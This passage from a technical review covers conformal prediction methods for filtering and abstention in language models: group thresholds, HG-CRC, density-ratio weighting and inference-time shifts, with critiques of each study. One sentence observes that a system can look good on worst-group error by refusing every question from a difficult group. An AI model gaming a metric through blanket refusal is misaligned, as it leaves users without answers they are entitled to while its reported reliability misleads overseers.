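The experiment used 300 answers in each of eight categories, such as books, cities and artworks. In each of 100 random splits, 30% of the answers trained the network, 40% set the threshold and 30% tested the result. The target coverage was 80%. The average gap in the table is the distance between a category's mean coverage and the target, averaged over the eight categories.

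| Method | Mistral 7B, range across categories | Average gap, points | Gemma-3 12B, range across categories | Average gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 73–86% | 3.60 | 65–88% | 6.45 |
| Rescaled scores | 79–82% | 0.87 | 78–81% | 0.85 |
| Separate threshold per category | 80–81% | 0.33 | 79–81% | 0.50 |
| Boosted scores with category indicators | 80–82% | 1.63 | 81–83% | 2.12 |

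Rescaling removed most of the gap without using category labels. The boosted method, which is Cherian and colleagues' method at a fixed error level, had a larger average gap, but its coverage was above the target in every category. With Gemma, it also deleted more claims than the other methods.

Rescaling mostly moved deletions from one category to another. For Gemma's answers about artworks, it raised coverage from 65% to 81% by deleting 89% of claims instead of 81%, while answers about inventions kept more of their text. Overall, rescaling kept 4.8 claims per answer, compared with 4.6 for the single threshold. Both methods deleted more than 80% of claims on average, so the filtered answers were short even at this lenient target.

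The average gap does not show how much coverage varied between splits. Each category's coverage varied by about five or six points with rescaling, and by three to five with a single threshold. A test set had about 90 answers per category, which accounts for around four points of variation. The rest comes from having fewer answers to set the threshold and from differences in the trained network.

The categories also made the task easier than it might be in practice. A plot in the paper shows the prompts' embeddings in a separate cluster for each category, so the network could infer the category from the wording. The experiment doesn't show whether the network can also tell a famous landmark from an obscure one, and that kind of distinction was the main difficulty in the biography tests.

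### Choosing the features

A feature has to be available before anyone judges the answer, but it can use extra samples and verifier ratings. Features that depend only on the question also let a developer decide to look something up, or to decline to answer, before generating any samples.

The features should also be fixed before calibration, because the coverage proof requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be treated the same way. On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues departed slightly from this rule by ranking questions against the calibration set to define the hard group, but the effect was probably small because the ranking used no correctness labels. Choosing features after seeing which groups failed would be more serious. Gibbs and colleagues avoided this in their microscope test by learning the features on one half of the training images and calibrating on the other. They consider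 small later adjustments acceptable if the developer doesn't repeat them so often that the thresholds overfit one dataset.

A feature is useful only if it predicts failures that remain after filtering with a single threshold. If the model makes many mistakes on a topic but those mistakes get low claim scores, the filter already removes them, and the topic may not need its own threshold. A developer could run Braun and colleagues' classifier on spare labelled answers filtered with a single threshold, then keep the features that best predict the remaining failures.

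The number of features must be small relative to the number of labelled answers to avoid overfitting or oversized sets. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary regression fell noticeably short of its target with only five to ten features per 100 examples. With 1,000 labelled answers, a raw embedding's 768 numbers would be far too many.

Learning a few features from the data doesn't remove this limit. In *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (2024), the bound on a group's coverage error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share of prompts, so it is ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of prompts as for all prompts together.

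Users should be able to understand what the guarantee refers to, as they can with "90% of answers about medication" but not with "90% when questions are weighted by the square of their average verifier rating". Thresholds can still depend on obscure features, as long as the feature map also includes indicators for the groups named in the guarantee.

| Feature | When it is available | Main advantage | Main drawback |
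|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label | Before the answer | Users understand it | Hides differences between famous and obscure subjects |
| Popularity, such as page views | Before the answer | Predicted low coverage in biographies | Many subjects have no page |
| Prompt embedding | Before the answer | Needs no hand-made categories | Hard to explain, and contains many numbers |
| Disagreement between samples | After extra sampling | Reflects the model's own uncertainty | Misses errors that the model repeats |
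| Verifier ratings | After the answer | Rates the actual candidates | Misses what the verifier gets wrong |

Sampling disagreement is less reliable than its popularity suggests. Azizi found that it scored 0.70 at identifying questions with no correct sample, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on labelled examples scored 0.78. Both needed 50 samples per question.

Verifier ratings are convenient features in CFC because the method already computes them, but using them both to score answers and to estimate difficulty means that the verifier's errors affect both. For example, a verifier might give poor ratings to correct answers that use historical place names instead of modern ones. If the wrong candidates get good ratings, the average rating makes the question look easy, and the cut-off becomes stricter when it should be looser. An indicator for history questions would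 reveal the problem because it doesn't come from the verifier.

This favours combining a few topic indicators with one measure of difficulty. Ten separate topics and a verifier rating need 11 coefficients, which leaves about 90 labelled answers per coefficient in a calibration set of 1,000. The regression would guarantee average coverage within each topic, and the rating could make coverage more even between the topic's easy and hard questions. Guaranteeing coverage for the hard questions in each topic would need ten more indicators, and some of them would apply to very few labelled answers.

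## Groups with few calibration examples, 2023–2026

A guarantee for a named group needs enough labelled answers from that group, at least nine at α = 0.1. When a group has too few, several methods published from 2023 to 2026 add examples from other groups. This works only if the groups are similar, which is hard to check with so little data. The rare group also usually loses its exact guarantee.

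### Clustering groups with similar scores

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, studied image classifiers with up to 1,000 categories. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single threshold had 89.8% coverage overall, but only 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos. Their method gives the same threshold to categories whose conformity scores have similar distributions:

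1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On the first part, summarize each category by a few quantiles of its scores, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group categories with similar summaries.
3. On the second part, compute an ordinary split conformal threshold for each cluster, using all of its examples.
4. Give the single global threshold to any category with too few examples in the first part (fewer than nine at α = 0.1).

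The guarantee is exact for each cluster as a whole. For one category in a cluster, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two categories in the cluster. If ε is 0.08 and the target is 90%, the category has at least 82% coverage.

The developer doesn't know ε and can't estimate it well from small groups. Even if two topics had identical score distributions, their sample distributions would typically differ by about 0.25 with 20 examples each. In step 4, the rarest groups get the same global threshold that caused the original problem.

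The table shows results on ImageNet. Each cell gives the average gap between a category's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points, followed by the average number of labels in a prediction set.

| Average examples per category | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
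| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

When categories average ten examples each, many have fewer than the minimum of nine, and separate calibration has to include all of those categories in every prediction set. Clustering avoids this and does best with about 20 to 75 examples per category. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most categories have fewer than about ten examples, and separate thresholds when even the rarest has at least about 100. They mention groups defined by input features, such as topics, as future work.

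### Averaging thresholds and sharing score patterns

Another option is to move a small group's threshold towards the global one. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, use the weighted average

w × (group's own threshold) + (1 − w) × (global threshold), with w = n/(n + 50),

where n is the number of calibration examples in the group. Suppose the global threshold is 0.62 and a topic with 25 examples has a threshold of 0.92. Then w is 1/3 and the combined threshold is 0.72. This reduces the noise in the topic's own threshold, but it introduces a bias if the topic really does need a stricter one.

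An average of two thresholds no longer has a known rank among the scores, so the coverage proof fails. Rafe and Das offer no other guarantee. The formula also doesn't help groups below the minimum size, because the group's own threshold is infinite and so is any average that includes it. The smallest group in their data had 32 calibration examples.

Rafe and Das tested the method on a survey of 4,591 US adults, predicting each person's view of AI's future impact on a five-point scale. They divided people into 12 groups by race and education, and measured the gap in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups in each of 100 random splits. For their best predictor, the gap averaged 13.5 percentage points with a single threshold, 14.7 with a separate threshold for each group, and 13.3 with the weighted average. They conclude that calibrating groups separately can make coverage less even.

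The results for each group suggest that separate thresholds did even out average coverage. Averaged over the splits, group coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% with a single threshold, from 89.7% to 93.5% with separate thresholds, and from 89.5% to 92.9% with the weighted average. The gap between groups within each split is mostly noise, because the smallest groups had only about 30 to 50 test respondents. Even if every group had 90% coverage, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points. Separate thresholds also added some noise, which matters to a developer who calibrates only once.

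Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, proposed sharing data without fixed groups. In their method, SGCP, a neural network learns a few typical score distributions and describes each case as a mixture of them. Suppose a score of 0.7 is at the 95th percentile of an "easy" distribution and the 60th of a "hard" one. For a case that is 20% easy and 80% hard, the score is at percentile 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67. SGCP converts every conformity score to a percentile in this way, then uses split conformal prediction to find one threshold for the percentiles.

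This method guarantees only marginal coverage. A group's coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between the group's cumulative percentile distribution and the one for all cases. Δ can be large if the network fits a rare group poorly.

Zhong, Tai and colleagues tested SGCP on simulated patients, nursery-school applications, hospital records and images of breast tissue. It reduced the average gap between group coverage and the 90% target from 14.5 to 4.2 percentage points on the simulated data and from 20.4 to 11.8 on the nursery data. But the baseline, a single threshold, had only 84% overall coverage on the nursery data, when it should average at least 90% if the data are exchangeable. SGCP's gains on the nursery data may therefore partly reflect a problem with the baseline or with how the team prepared the data.

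### Falling back to a larger group

A developer with only 12 labelled answers about tropical diseases could use the threshold for all infectious diseases. The guarantee then limits the failure rate to α across the larger group, called the parent. If the smaller group makes up a share π of the parent, its own failure rate can be as high as α/π. At α = 0.1, a group that makes up a tenth of its parent could have a failure rate of 100% without breaking the parent's guarantee.

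A more cautious fallback uses the larger group's threshold as a minimum for the smaller group's. In the study of Alzheimer's forecasts, Zhong and colleagues pooled scores across rounds of cross-validation to get more calibration patients per group, and kept each group's ranges at least as wide as those from the population threshold. For patients with two copies of the risk gene, coverage at a 90% target was 87% with a single threshold, 56% with separate thresholds and 91% with this method. Its ranges were nearly 50% wider than those from the single threshold.

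| Remedy | Exact guarantee | What the rare group gets | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Each cluster | At least 1 − α − ε with ε unknown, or only the global threshold | Images |
| Averaging with the global threshold | None | No bound | Survey answers |
| SGCP | All cases together | At least 1 − α − Δ, with Δ unknown | Simulated, tabular, clinical and image data |
| Parent's threshold | The parent group | A failure rate of up to α/π | Language models, in HG-CRC |

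None of these remedies keeps an exact guarantee for a group that is too small to calibrate alone. The studies of clustering, averaging and SGCP did not test language models.

### How HG-CRC works

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, applied the fallback to models that may decline to answer. Their method, HG-CRC, limits the error rate among the questions that the model answers. This rate excludes unanswered questions, whereas coverage counts an empty output as correct. Participation is the share of questions answered.

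The developer arranges the groups in a tree. The root contains all questions, the next level divides them by subject, and the lowest level divides each subject into easy, medium and hard questions. Each group in the tree is a node. Every question has an uncertainty score, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to its chosen answer. Calibration starts at the lowest nodes:

1. For each of 100 candidate thresholds, count the node's calibration questions with scores at or below the threshold, and count how many of them the model answered wrongly.
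2. From these two counts, calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper confidence limit on the true error rate.
3. Certify the node at the largest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If no threshold passes, leave the node uncertified.
4. Before moving up to the parent, remove the questions that the certified node would answer. The parent's threshold then depends only on the kinds of question that will reach it.

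A new question starts at its lowest node. If that node is uncertified, or the question's score is above the node's threshold, the question moves up to the parent. The model abstains if no node on the way to the root accepts the question.

The bounds should hold for all the nodes at once. If 20 independent groups each had a 5% chance of a wrong bound, the chance of at least one wrong bound would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. HG-CRC uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ, the permitted chance of any wrong bound, by the number of nodes. The chance that any bound fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below δ even if the groups overlap. Mondrian calibration doesn't provide a guarantee that covers all the thresholds at once.

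### The 29 and 44 answered questions

If the model makes no errors on the calibration questions it answers at some threshold, the node needs at least 29 answered questions to give 95% confidence that the model's true error rate is at most 10%, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. The same minimum applies to 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

With five nodes, each bound may fail with only 1% probability. Since 0.9⁴³ = 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.0097, the minimum rises to 44 calibration examples. A single error raises it to 64.

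Salem and colleagues include a node in the tree if it has at least 30 calibration questions, answered or not. In a tree of five nodes, a node with between 30 and 43 questions can never pass, even if the model gets all of them right. It still counts in the Bonferroni correction, so it makes the test stricter for the other nodes. However, doubling the number of nodes adds only about seven questions to the minimum needed to pass. The main difficulty is finding 44 answered questions in a rare group.

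### A node's error rate and a group's error rate

The bound for a node applies only to questions answered at that node. A group's questions can also be answered higher up the tree, where the bound averages over several groups.

| Where the model answers | Hard questions | Other questions | Error rate at the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node for hard questions | 100 answered, 10 wrong | – | 10% |
| Parent node | 50 answered, 15 wrong | 100 answered, 0 wrong | 10% |

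Both nodes in this example meet the 10% limit, but the model answers 150 hard questions and gets 25 wrong, an error rate of about 17%. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that each group's overall error rate is below the limit. A group without a certified node has even less protection, because only the parent's average covers its questions.

The theorem also requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree. Otherwise, the questions that reach a parent depend on thresholds fitted to those same questions. The experiments reused the data, which adds an error term for each node, equal to the chance that one more calibration question would change the decision to answer. This chance averaged less than 0.5%, but its largest estimated value on the main benchmark was 0.34. With five nodes, terms of that size would push the permitted chance of failure above 100%, so the bound would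 guarantee nothing. The theorem does apply when the data is split between levels, and splitting it reduced participation by only 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points.

### Results on two benchmarks

The main tests used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, and three small models with downloadable weights. Salem and colleagues randomly split the questions in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. They set δ to 5% and counted a violation whenever the error rate among answered test questions exceeded 10%. Each cell in the last two columns gives participation, the average error rate among answered questions, and the share of splits with a violation.

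| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Single threshold | HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9%, 7.0%, 11.0% | 47.8%, 1.8%, 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5%, 6.7%, 9.0% | 47.5%, 2.0%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4%, 5.4%, 9.4% | 8.4%, 2.5%, 3.0% |

Even with no violations in 500 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.6%. This bound applies only to new splits of the same 1,172 questions.

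For Qwen3-4B, participation fell from 85% to 48%. Without the Bonferroni correction, it would have fallen to 58%, still with no violations, so the correction accounts for about 10 of the 37 percentage points of the drop.

HG-CRC did much worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and no useful threshold passed, so they answered almost no questions with either method. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1% of questions with a single threshold and 2.7% with HG-CRC. Even then, the error rate in its worst group exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points on average. The tree has many more nodes on this benchmark, and removing the Bonferroni correction raised the violation rate from 0.6% to 14%, though the models answered fewer than 2% of questions in both cases.

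Worst-group error excludes any group in which the model answers no questions. A system can therefore score well by refusing every question from a difficult group, even though this makes it useless to the people who ask those questions.

### Difficulty groups made from the score itself

The version of ARC that the team used has no subject labels, so all its questions belong to one subject, science. The baseline with a separate threshold per subject therefore gave results identical to those of the single threshold. It also means that the violation rates in the table describe all answered questions together, not the worst difficulty group.

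The difficulty groups are based on the uncertainty score. Questions in the lowest third of scores count as easy, those in the highest third as hard, and the rest as medium. With only one subject, whether HG-CRC answers a question depends only on its score. If the model makes more errors as the score rises, the result will be close to a single, stricter threshold.

Salem and colleagues also tuned a single threshold to answer the same share of questions as HG-CRC, then measured how often the error rate in the worst difficulty group exceeded 10%. For Qwen3-4B, it did so in 1.0% of trials with either method. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in 2.0% of trials with the tuned threshold and 2.2% with HG-CRC. The ordinary single threshold, which answered far more questions, exceeded the limit in 70–96% of trials. The team acknowledges that HG-CRC's advantage comes mostly from answering fewer questions.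 HG-CRC does add an automatic way to find a safe answer rate, which the tuned threshold had to copy.

Another comparison in the paper used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions for calibration, but half of the test questions were hard. With a single threshold, the overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty groups, without the tree or the Bonferroni correction, reduced these shares to 0%, 0% and 11%. Qwen3-4B's average error rate with the single threshold was 9.9%, so many of the trials above 10% must have exceeded it only slightly.

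The test defined difficulty by the score, so adding hard questions meant adding high-scoring ones, which is particularly damaging for a threshold on that score. The team repeated the test using another model's scores to define difficulty. The single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31–39% of trials, compared with 2–7% for separate thresholds. A changed mix of questions is therefore a real problem for the single threshold, but neither version of the test measures what the tree adds. Density-ratio weighting is another way to correct for such a change.

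### Choosing the largest threshold that passes

For Qwen3-4B, the single threshold exceeded its limit in 11% of trials even when the mix did not change, more than the 5% that δ allowed. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, which makes the Clopper–Pearson bound loose. But a loose bound should make the method abstain more, not exceed its limit, and the bound is valid at any sample size if the threshold is fixed in advance.

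HG-CRC and the single-threshold method both check 100 thresholds and use the largest one that passes, instead of fixing a threshold in advance. A threshold that is too permissive can pass by luck, and checking more of them raises the chance that at least one does. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same questions, so this chance is less than the sum of the individual chances, but it can still exceed δ. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of chemical identification, corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of checks. Its method searches by repeated halving, which takes at most ten checks for 586 calibration questions.

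The table shows how such a correction would change the sample size for HG-CRC at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Correction | Permitted failure chance per check | Answers needed with no errors | Answers needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node, one threshold | 5% | 29 | 46 |
| Five nodes, one threshold each | 1% | 44 | 64 |
| Five nodes, ten thresholds each | 0.1% | 66 | 89 |
| Five nodes, 100 thresholds each | 0.01% | 88 | 113 |

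HG-CRC's proof relies on a "monotone" selection rule, but the error rate among answered questions can go up or down as the threshold rises. If one of the five most confident answers is wrong, the error rate is 20%, and accepting the next 20 answers, all correct, lowers it to 4%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related method that doesn't use the Clopper–Pearson bound. It gives an exact example in which taking the largest passing threshold fails to meet the target, even though the data are independent draws from one source.

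The search therefore leaves a gap in the guarantee, but it may not explain the 11%. The trials compare the limit with the error rate in a test half of 586 questions, which is a noisy estimate. Suppose a fixed threshold answers 996 of the 1,172 questions and gets 88 of them wrong, an error rate of 8.8%. Each half then has about 498 answered questions, and the threshold passes calibration if that half has at most 38 errors. The test half then has at least 50 errors, just over 10%, so the trial counts as a violation. A random split does this about 11% of the time, even though there was no search and the threshold's overall error rate is within the limit.

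The match with the reported figure is partly luck, because the real threshold changes from trial to trial. Lowering δ to 2.5% reduced the violation rate to 5.4%, but the rate would fall under either explanation. A simulation with known error rates could separate the two effects.

Fixed-sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* (2021) applies to this kind of problem, lets the developer search without dividing δ by the number of thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

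Starting with the strictest threshold usually fails at once, because too few answers clear it. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) sets the thresholds using separate training data and starts with one that enough answers should clear to pass the test if none of them are wrong. The experiments used seven small models on school mathematics problems, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model and a target error rate of three-quarters of each model's ordinary rate. The method accepted 16% of answers on average, compared with 5% for a search with a Bonferroni correction.

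### When a certificate is rarely issued

A correctly calibrated node can still be unreliable when its group is small. The limit δ applies across all calibration sets, including those that leave the node uncertified and so can't produce a wrong certificate. Balaji shows that if a node passes with probability p, the chance that a given certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/p. For example, in a tree of five nodes, each allowed a 1% chance of failure, a rare group's node might pass for only 2% of calibration sets. Half of those certificates could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

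Balaji simulated this using a search with a Bonferroni correction and known error rates. In every setting, at most 0.3% of calibration sets led to a wrong certificate. But in one setting, only 0.4% of calibration sets led to any certificate, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In the seven settings with enough wrong certificates to measure, the typical one had a true error rate only 4–12% above the target in relative terms, or 10.4–11.2% for a target of 10%.

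## Prompts and models that differ from calibration, 2025–2026

Borrowing examples from other groups doesn't help if the calibration set no longer resembles users' prompts. Mohri and Hashimoto warned in 2024 that their guarantee could fail if the prompts changed drastically. The weighted threshold from 2019 corrects for a changed mix of prompts, but it requires a density ratio for each prompt, and nobody knows these ratios for text. In 2025 and 2026, several teams estimated the ratios from data. Two other teams studied changes that make the same question more or less likely to get a correct output, which prompt weights can't correct.

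### Estimating density ratios for prompts

The usual method needs labelled calibration answers and a batch of recent prompts, which can be unlabelled:

1. Convert every prompt to an embedding.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a prompt comes from the recent batch and not from the calibration set.
3. Convert this probability to a density ratio: p/(1 − p), multiplied by the number of calibration prompts and divided by the number of recent ones.
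4. Use the ratios as weights for the calibration scores.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts and 500 recent ones. Medical questions make up 5% of the calibration prompts (50) and 20% of the recent ones (100). A good classifier gives a medical question a probability of 100/150, or two-thirds, of being recent, so the odds are 2. Multiplying the odds by 1,000/500 gives a density ratio of 4, which matches 20% divided by 5%.

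Embeddings have many dimensions, so a classifier can find differences between groups of prompts where none exist. With 384 numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can usually separate two random groups from the same source perfectly if they contain fewer than about 770 prompts in total. It then gives every calibration prompt odds close to zero, and the relative weights are mostly noise. A simpler classifier or a penalty on complexity reduces this problem.

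Extreme weights make the threshold unstable even when the weights are accurate. A developer can cap them, but the threshold is then calibrated for a different mix of prompts. Suppose a topic makes up 2% of calibration prompts and 40% of recent ones, so its density ratio is 20. If the developer caps the ratio at 5, the topic gets only about 14% of the total weight instead of 40%. Coverage on recent prompts will be too low if the topic is hard.

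### A topic missing from the calibration set

If the calibration set contains no questions about tax law, reweighting cannot make it represent them. The true density ratio for a tax question is infinite. With exact ratios, the weighted method would delete every claim in the answer, which avoids false claims but leaves nothing useful. With estimated or capped ratios, it applies a threshold calibrated on other topics, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. For example, if 20% of recent prompts are about tax law and every tax answer fails, 90% coverage on the other prompts gives average coverage of 72%.

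Published proofs assume a finite limit on the density ratio, which measures how much more common a prompt is in recent use than in the calibration data. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for filtering claims while the mix of prompts keeps changing, makes this assumption. A developer can look for violations by training a classifier to distinguish recent prompts from calibration prompts, then checking which ones it identifies as recent with near certainty. If these share a topic, the remedy is to label some answers on that topic.

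### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) changes the weighted threshold to keep it from becoming infinite. In the 2019 method, an unusual prompt's own weight can be so large that the threshold becomes infinite and the method has to return every possible answer. The paper replaces this weight with a number λ that depends only on the calibration prompts and the classifier. By default, λ is the largest calibration weight.

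Every prompt in the recent batch then has the same threshold. At α = 0.1, the threshold is infinite only if the largest calibration weight exceeds one-ninth of the total calibration weight. If all the weights are equal, the method is the same as ordinary split conformal prediction.

With the default λ, multiplying every calibration weight by the same number does not change the threshold. If the classifier gives every calibration prompt a weight of 0.01, λ is also 0.01 and the threshold is the ordinary one. Lin and colleagues say the method becomes more cautious when all the weights are low, which would indicate that the calibration set has little in common with the recent prompts. But with this λ, it becomes more cautious when the weights are uneven, so it can miss a topic that is equally far from everything in the calibration set.

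Their main theorem holds for any weights that don't depend on the recent prompts' unknown labels, as long as λ is at least as large as the largest weight. It gives

coverage ≥ 1 − α − average of (π_1 × TV_1 + … + π_n × TV_n),

where π_i is the share of the total weight on calibration example i, and TV_i measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores changes when score i and the hidden score trade places. TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the scores are exchangeable and the weights equal, every TV_i is zero and the usual guarantee returns. If every TV_i is 0.05 and α = 0.1, coverage is at least about 85%.

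A developer can't calculate these distances without labels for the recent prompts, so they can't use the theorem to promise users a specific figure. The theorem applies to both estimated and equal weights, so it also doesn't show that the estimated ones work better.

Lin and colleagues also derive a version of their main theorem that compares the score distributions of individual prompts. It suggests that coverage will be close to the target if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions and most of the weight is on calibration prompts close to the new one. However, this version can greatly overstate the error. Suppose there is no shift, half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the two kinds never have the same scores. With equal weights, the main theorem then gives an error of zero, while this version gives about 100 percentage points.

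An upper bound on coverage adds λ's share of the total weight. This share lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. For n_eff = 100, that is about 1% to 9%. The method can therefore raise coverage simply by being stricter, apart from any benefit of matching the new mix.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Lin and colleagues tested 16 models with downloadable weights, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now old. They used 10,000 multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, with six options per question. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, they calibrated on one subject and tested on the other, with a target coverage of 90%.

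With an ordinary threshold, every model had some subject pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models were below it on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls less common, but it produced moderately larger answer sets. Changing the embedding model or the classifier made little difference.

Small shortfalls could occur by chance, without any shift. With about 590 questions per subject, measured coverage would vary by almost two percentage points between pairs, and about half of the pairs would be below 90%, even if all subjects were equally hard. The severe shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. The team plotted all the pairs together, so the results don't show which subjects transfer badly.

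Coverage rose most for the pairs with the lowest ordinary coverage, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that their method adapts to the shift. But a stricter level for every pair would produce a similar pattern, since coverage already at 97% can't rise much. When they set λ below the largest weight, some pairs with a large shift fell short of the target, which suggests that the extra strictness matters. An unweighted threshold with the same average set size would have been a better comparison.

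These results apply only partly to free text. The weights depend only on prompts, so a developer could calculate them the same way for a claim filter. But a multiple-choice model can always reach full coverage by returning all six options, while a set of sampled answers may contain no correct one. In long answers, errors also depend on what the model wrote, which may not be predictable from an embedding of the prompt. Lin and colleagues say that open-ended text will need new scores and tests.

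### Easy prompts for calibration and hard ones for testing

Noh and colleagues tested weighting on free text, using their claim filter MACI, which has a separate threshold for each risk group. They ranked medical answers from MedLFQA by how consistently the model repeated their claims in other samples, then put the more consistent answers in the calibration set and the less consistent ones in the test set. For the weighted runs, they estimated density ratios with a logistic classifier that used the mean and spread of the consistency scores and the lengths of the prompt and response. They then resampled the calibration set, drawing each answer with probability proportional to its estimated ratio, and ran MACI on the result.

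Each cell gives coverage, followed by retention.

| Target | False-claim risk | MACI | MACI with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Low | 68%, 83% | 76%, 72% |
| 80% | Medium | 65%, 77% | 84%, 56% |
| 80% | High | 77%, 62% | 75%, 67% |
| 90% | Low | 85%, 57% | 93%, 35% |
| 90% | Medium | 82%, 55% | 94%, 27% |
| 90% | High | 88%, 39% | 89%, 38% |

At the 80% target, reweighting corrected coverage in the medium-risk group, brought the low-risk group closer to the target and made the high-risk group slightly worse. The corrections also removed a lot of text. Retention in the medium-risk group fell from 77% to 56% at the 80% target and by half at the 90% target, where coverage overshot by four points. Noh and colleagues describe retention as comparable, but this is true only of the high-risk group.

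The group labels are also misleading here. MACI's risk index is based on the wording of the prompt and response, while the shift was in consistency. At the 80% target, the shift reduced coverage by only three points in the group labeled high-risk, so there was little coverage to restore.

Poor overlap between the calibration and test answers probably explains why the corrections were so uneven. Given one answer from each set, the classifier ranked the test answer as more test-like 94% of the time. If its log-odds followed two bell curves of equal width, 1,000 calibration answers would be equivalent to only about seven from the test mix by the effective-sample-size formula. Resampling the calibration set hides this loss because MACI counts copies of the same few answers as separate examples when it computes its thresholds.

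The test favoured weighting in one respect, because the classifier's features included the consistency score used to create the shift. A developer whose users have changed usually doesn't know which property to measure, and a classifier that lacks that property could leave the coverage gap in place.

### Changes that prompt weights cannot repair

Weighting assumes that each prompt has the same chance of a correct output as before. Running the calibration prompts again on the current system can test this assumption. If their conformity scores have the same distribution as before, any shift is in the prompts, and weights may help. If the scores have moved, the system itself has changed, and weighting may not correct for that. For example, if the prompts are identical to the calibration prompts, every density ratio is 1 and weighting leaves the threshold unchanged.

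Replacing the model that writes the answers is a distribution shift. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee for filtered answers is not robust to distribution shifts, and they conclude that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

Weights that depend on the response as well as the prompt could, in principle, still help with a new model. Whether a text is true doesn't depend on its source, and Hu and colleagues assume only that the labels have the same distribution given the prompt, the response and its claims. In practice, a classifier reduces the text to a few features. A weaker model may write answers with the same length and tone as a stronger model's but with more errors, and weights based on those features would not account for the extra errors.

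### Numerical precision and temperature

A model's outputs can also change when an operator stores its internal numbers at lower precision, often to save memory, or changes the temperature, which controls how concentrated the model's probabilities are on its most likely options. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested all 12 combinations of three precisions and four temperatures on eight small models. The tasks had fixed lists of answers, and the target coverage was 90%.

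Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose a model gives three one-word options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, and the third is correct. At temperature 2 the probabilities are 47%, 33% and 19%, and at temperature 0.5 they are 78%, 20% and 2%. If a developer calibrates at temperature 2 and the rule is to keep every option with a probability of at least 15%, the set includes the correct option at temperature 2 but excludes it at temperature 0.5. The model ranks the options in the same order at both temperatures, but the 15% threshold was set for the probabilities at temperature 2.

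The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models when they ran at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5.

| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting | Calibrated on all settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

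Coverage on a fourth benchmark, MobileActions, stayed within a few points of the target on average. The effects also varied between models, even within one family. On DBpedia-14, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the same kind of mismatch left Qwen2.5-3B below the target, with average coverage of 79.5% over the other settings, and Qwen2.5-7B above it, at 94.6%.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either precision or temperature alone can cause the problem. Their summaries don't establish this, because the calibration settings range over all 12 combinations even when the deployed temperature or precision is fixed. A table of coverage for pairs of settings that differ only in precision would show whether precision alone can cause it.

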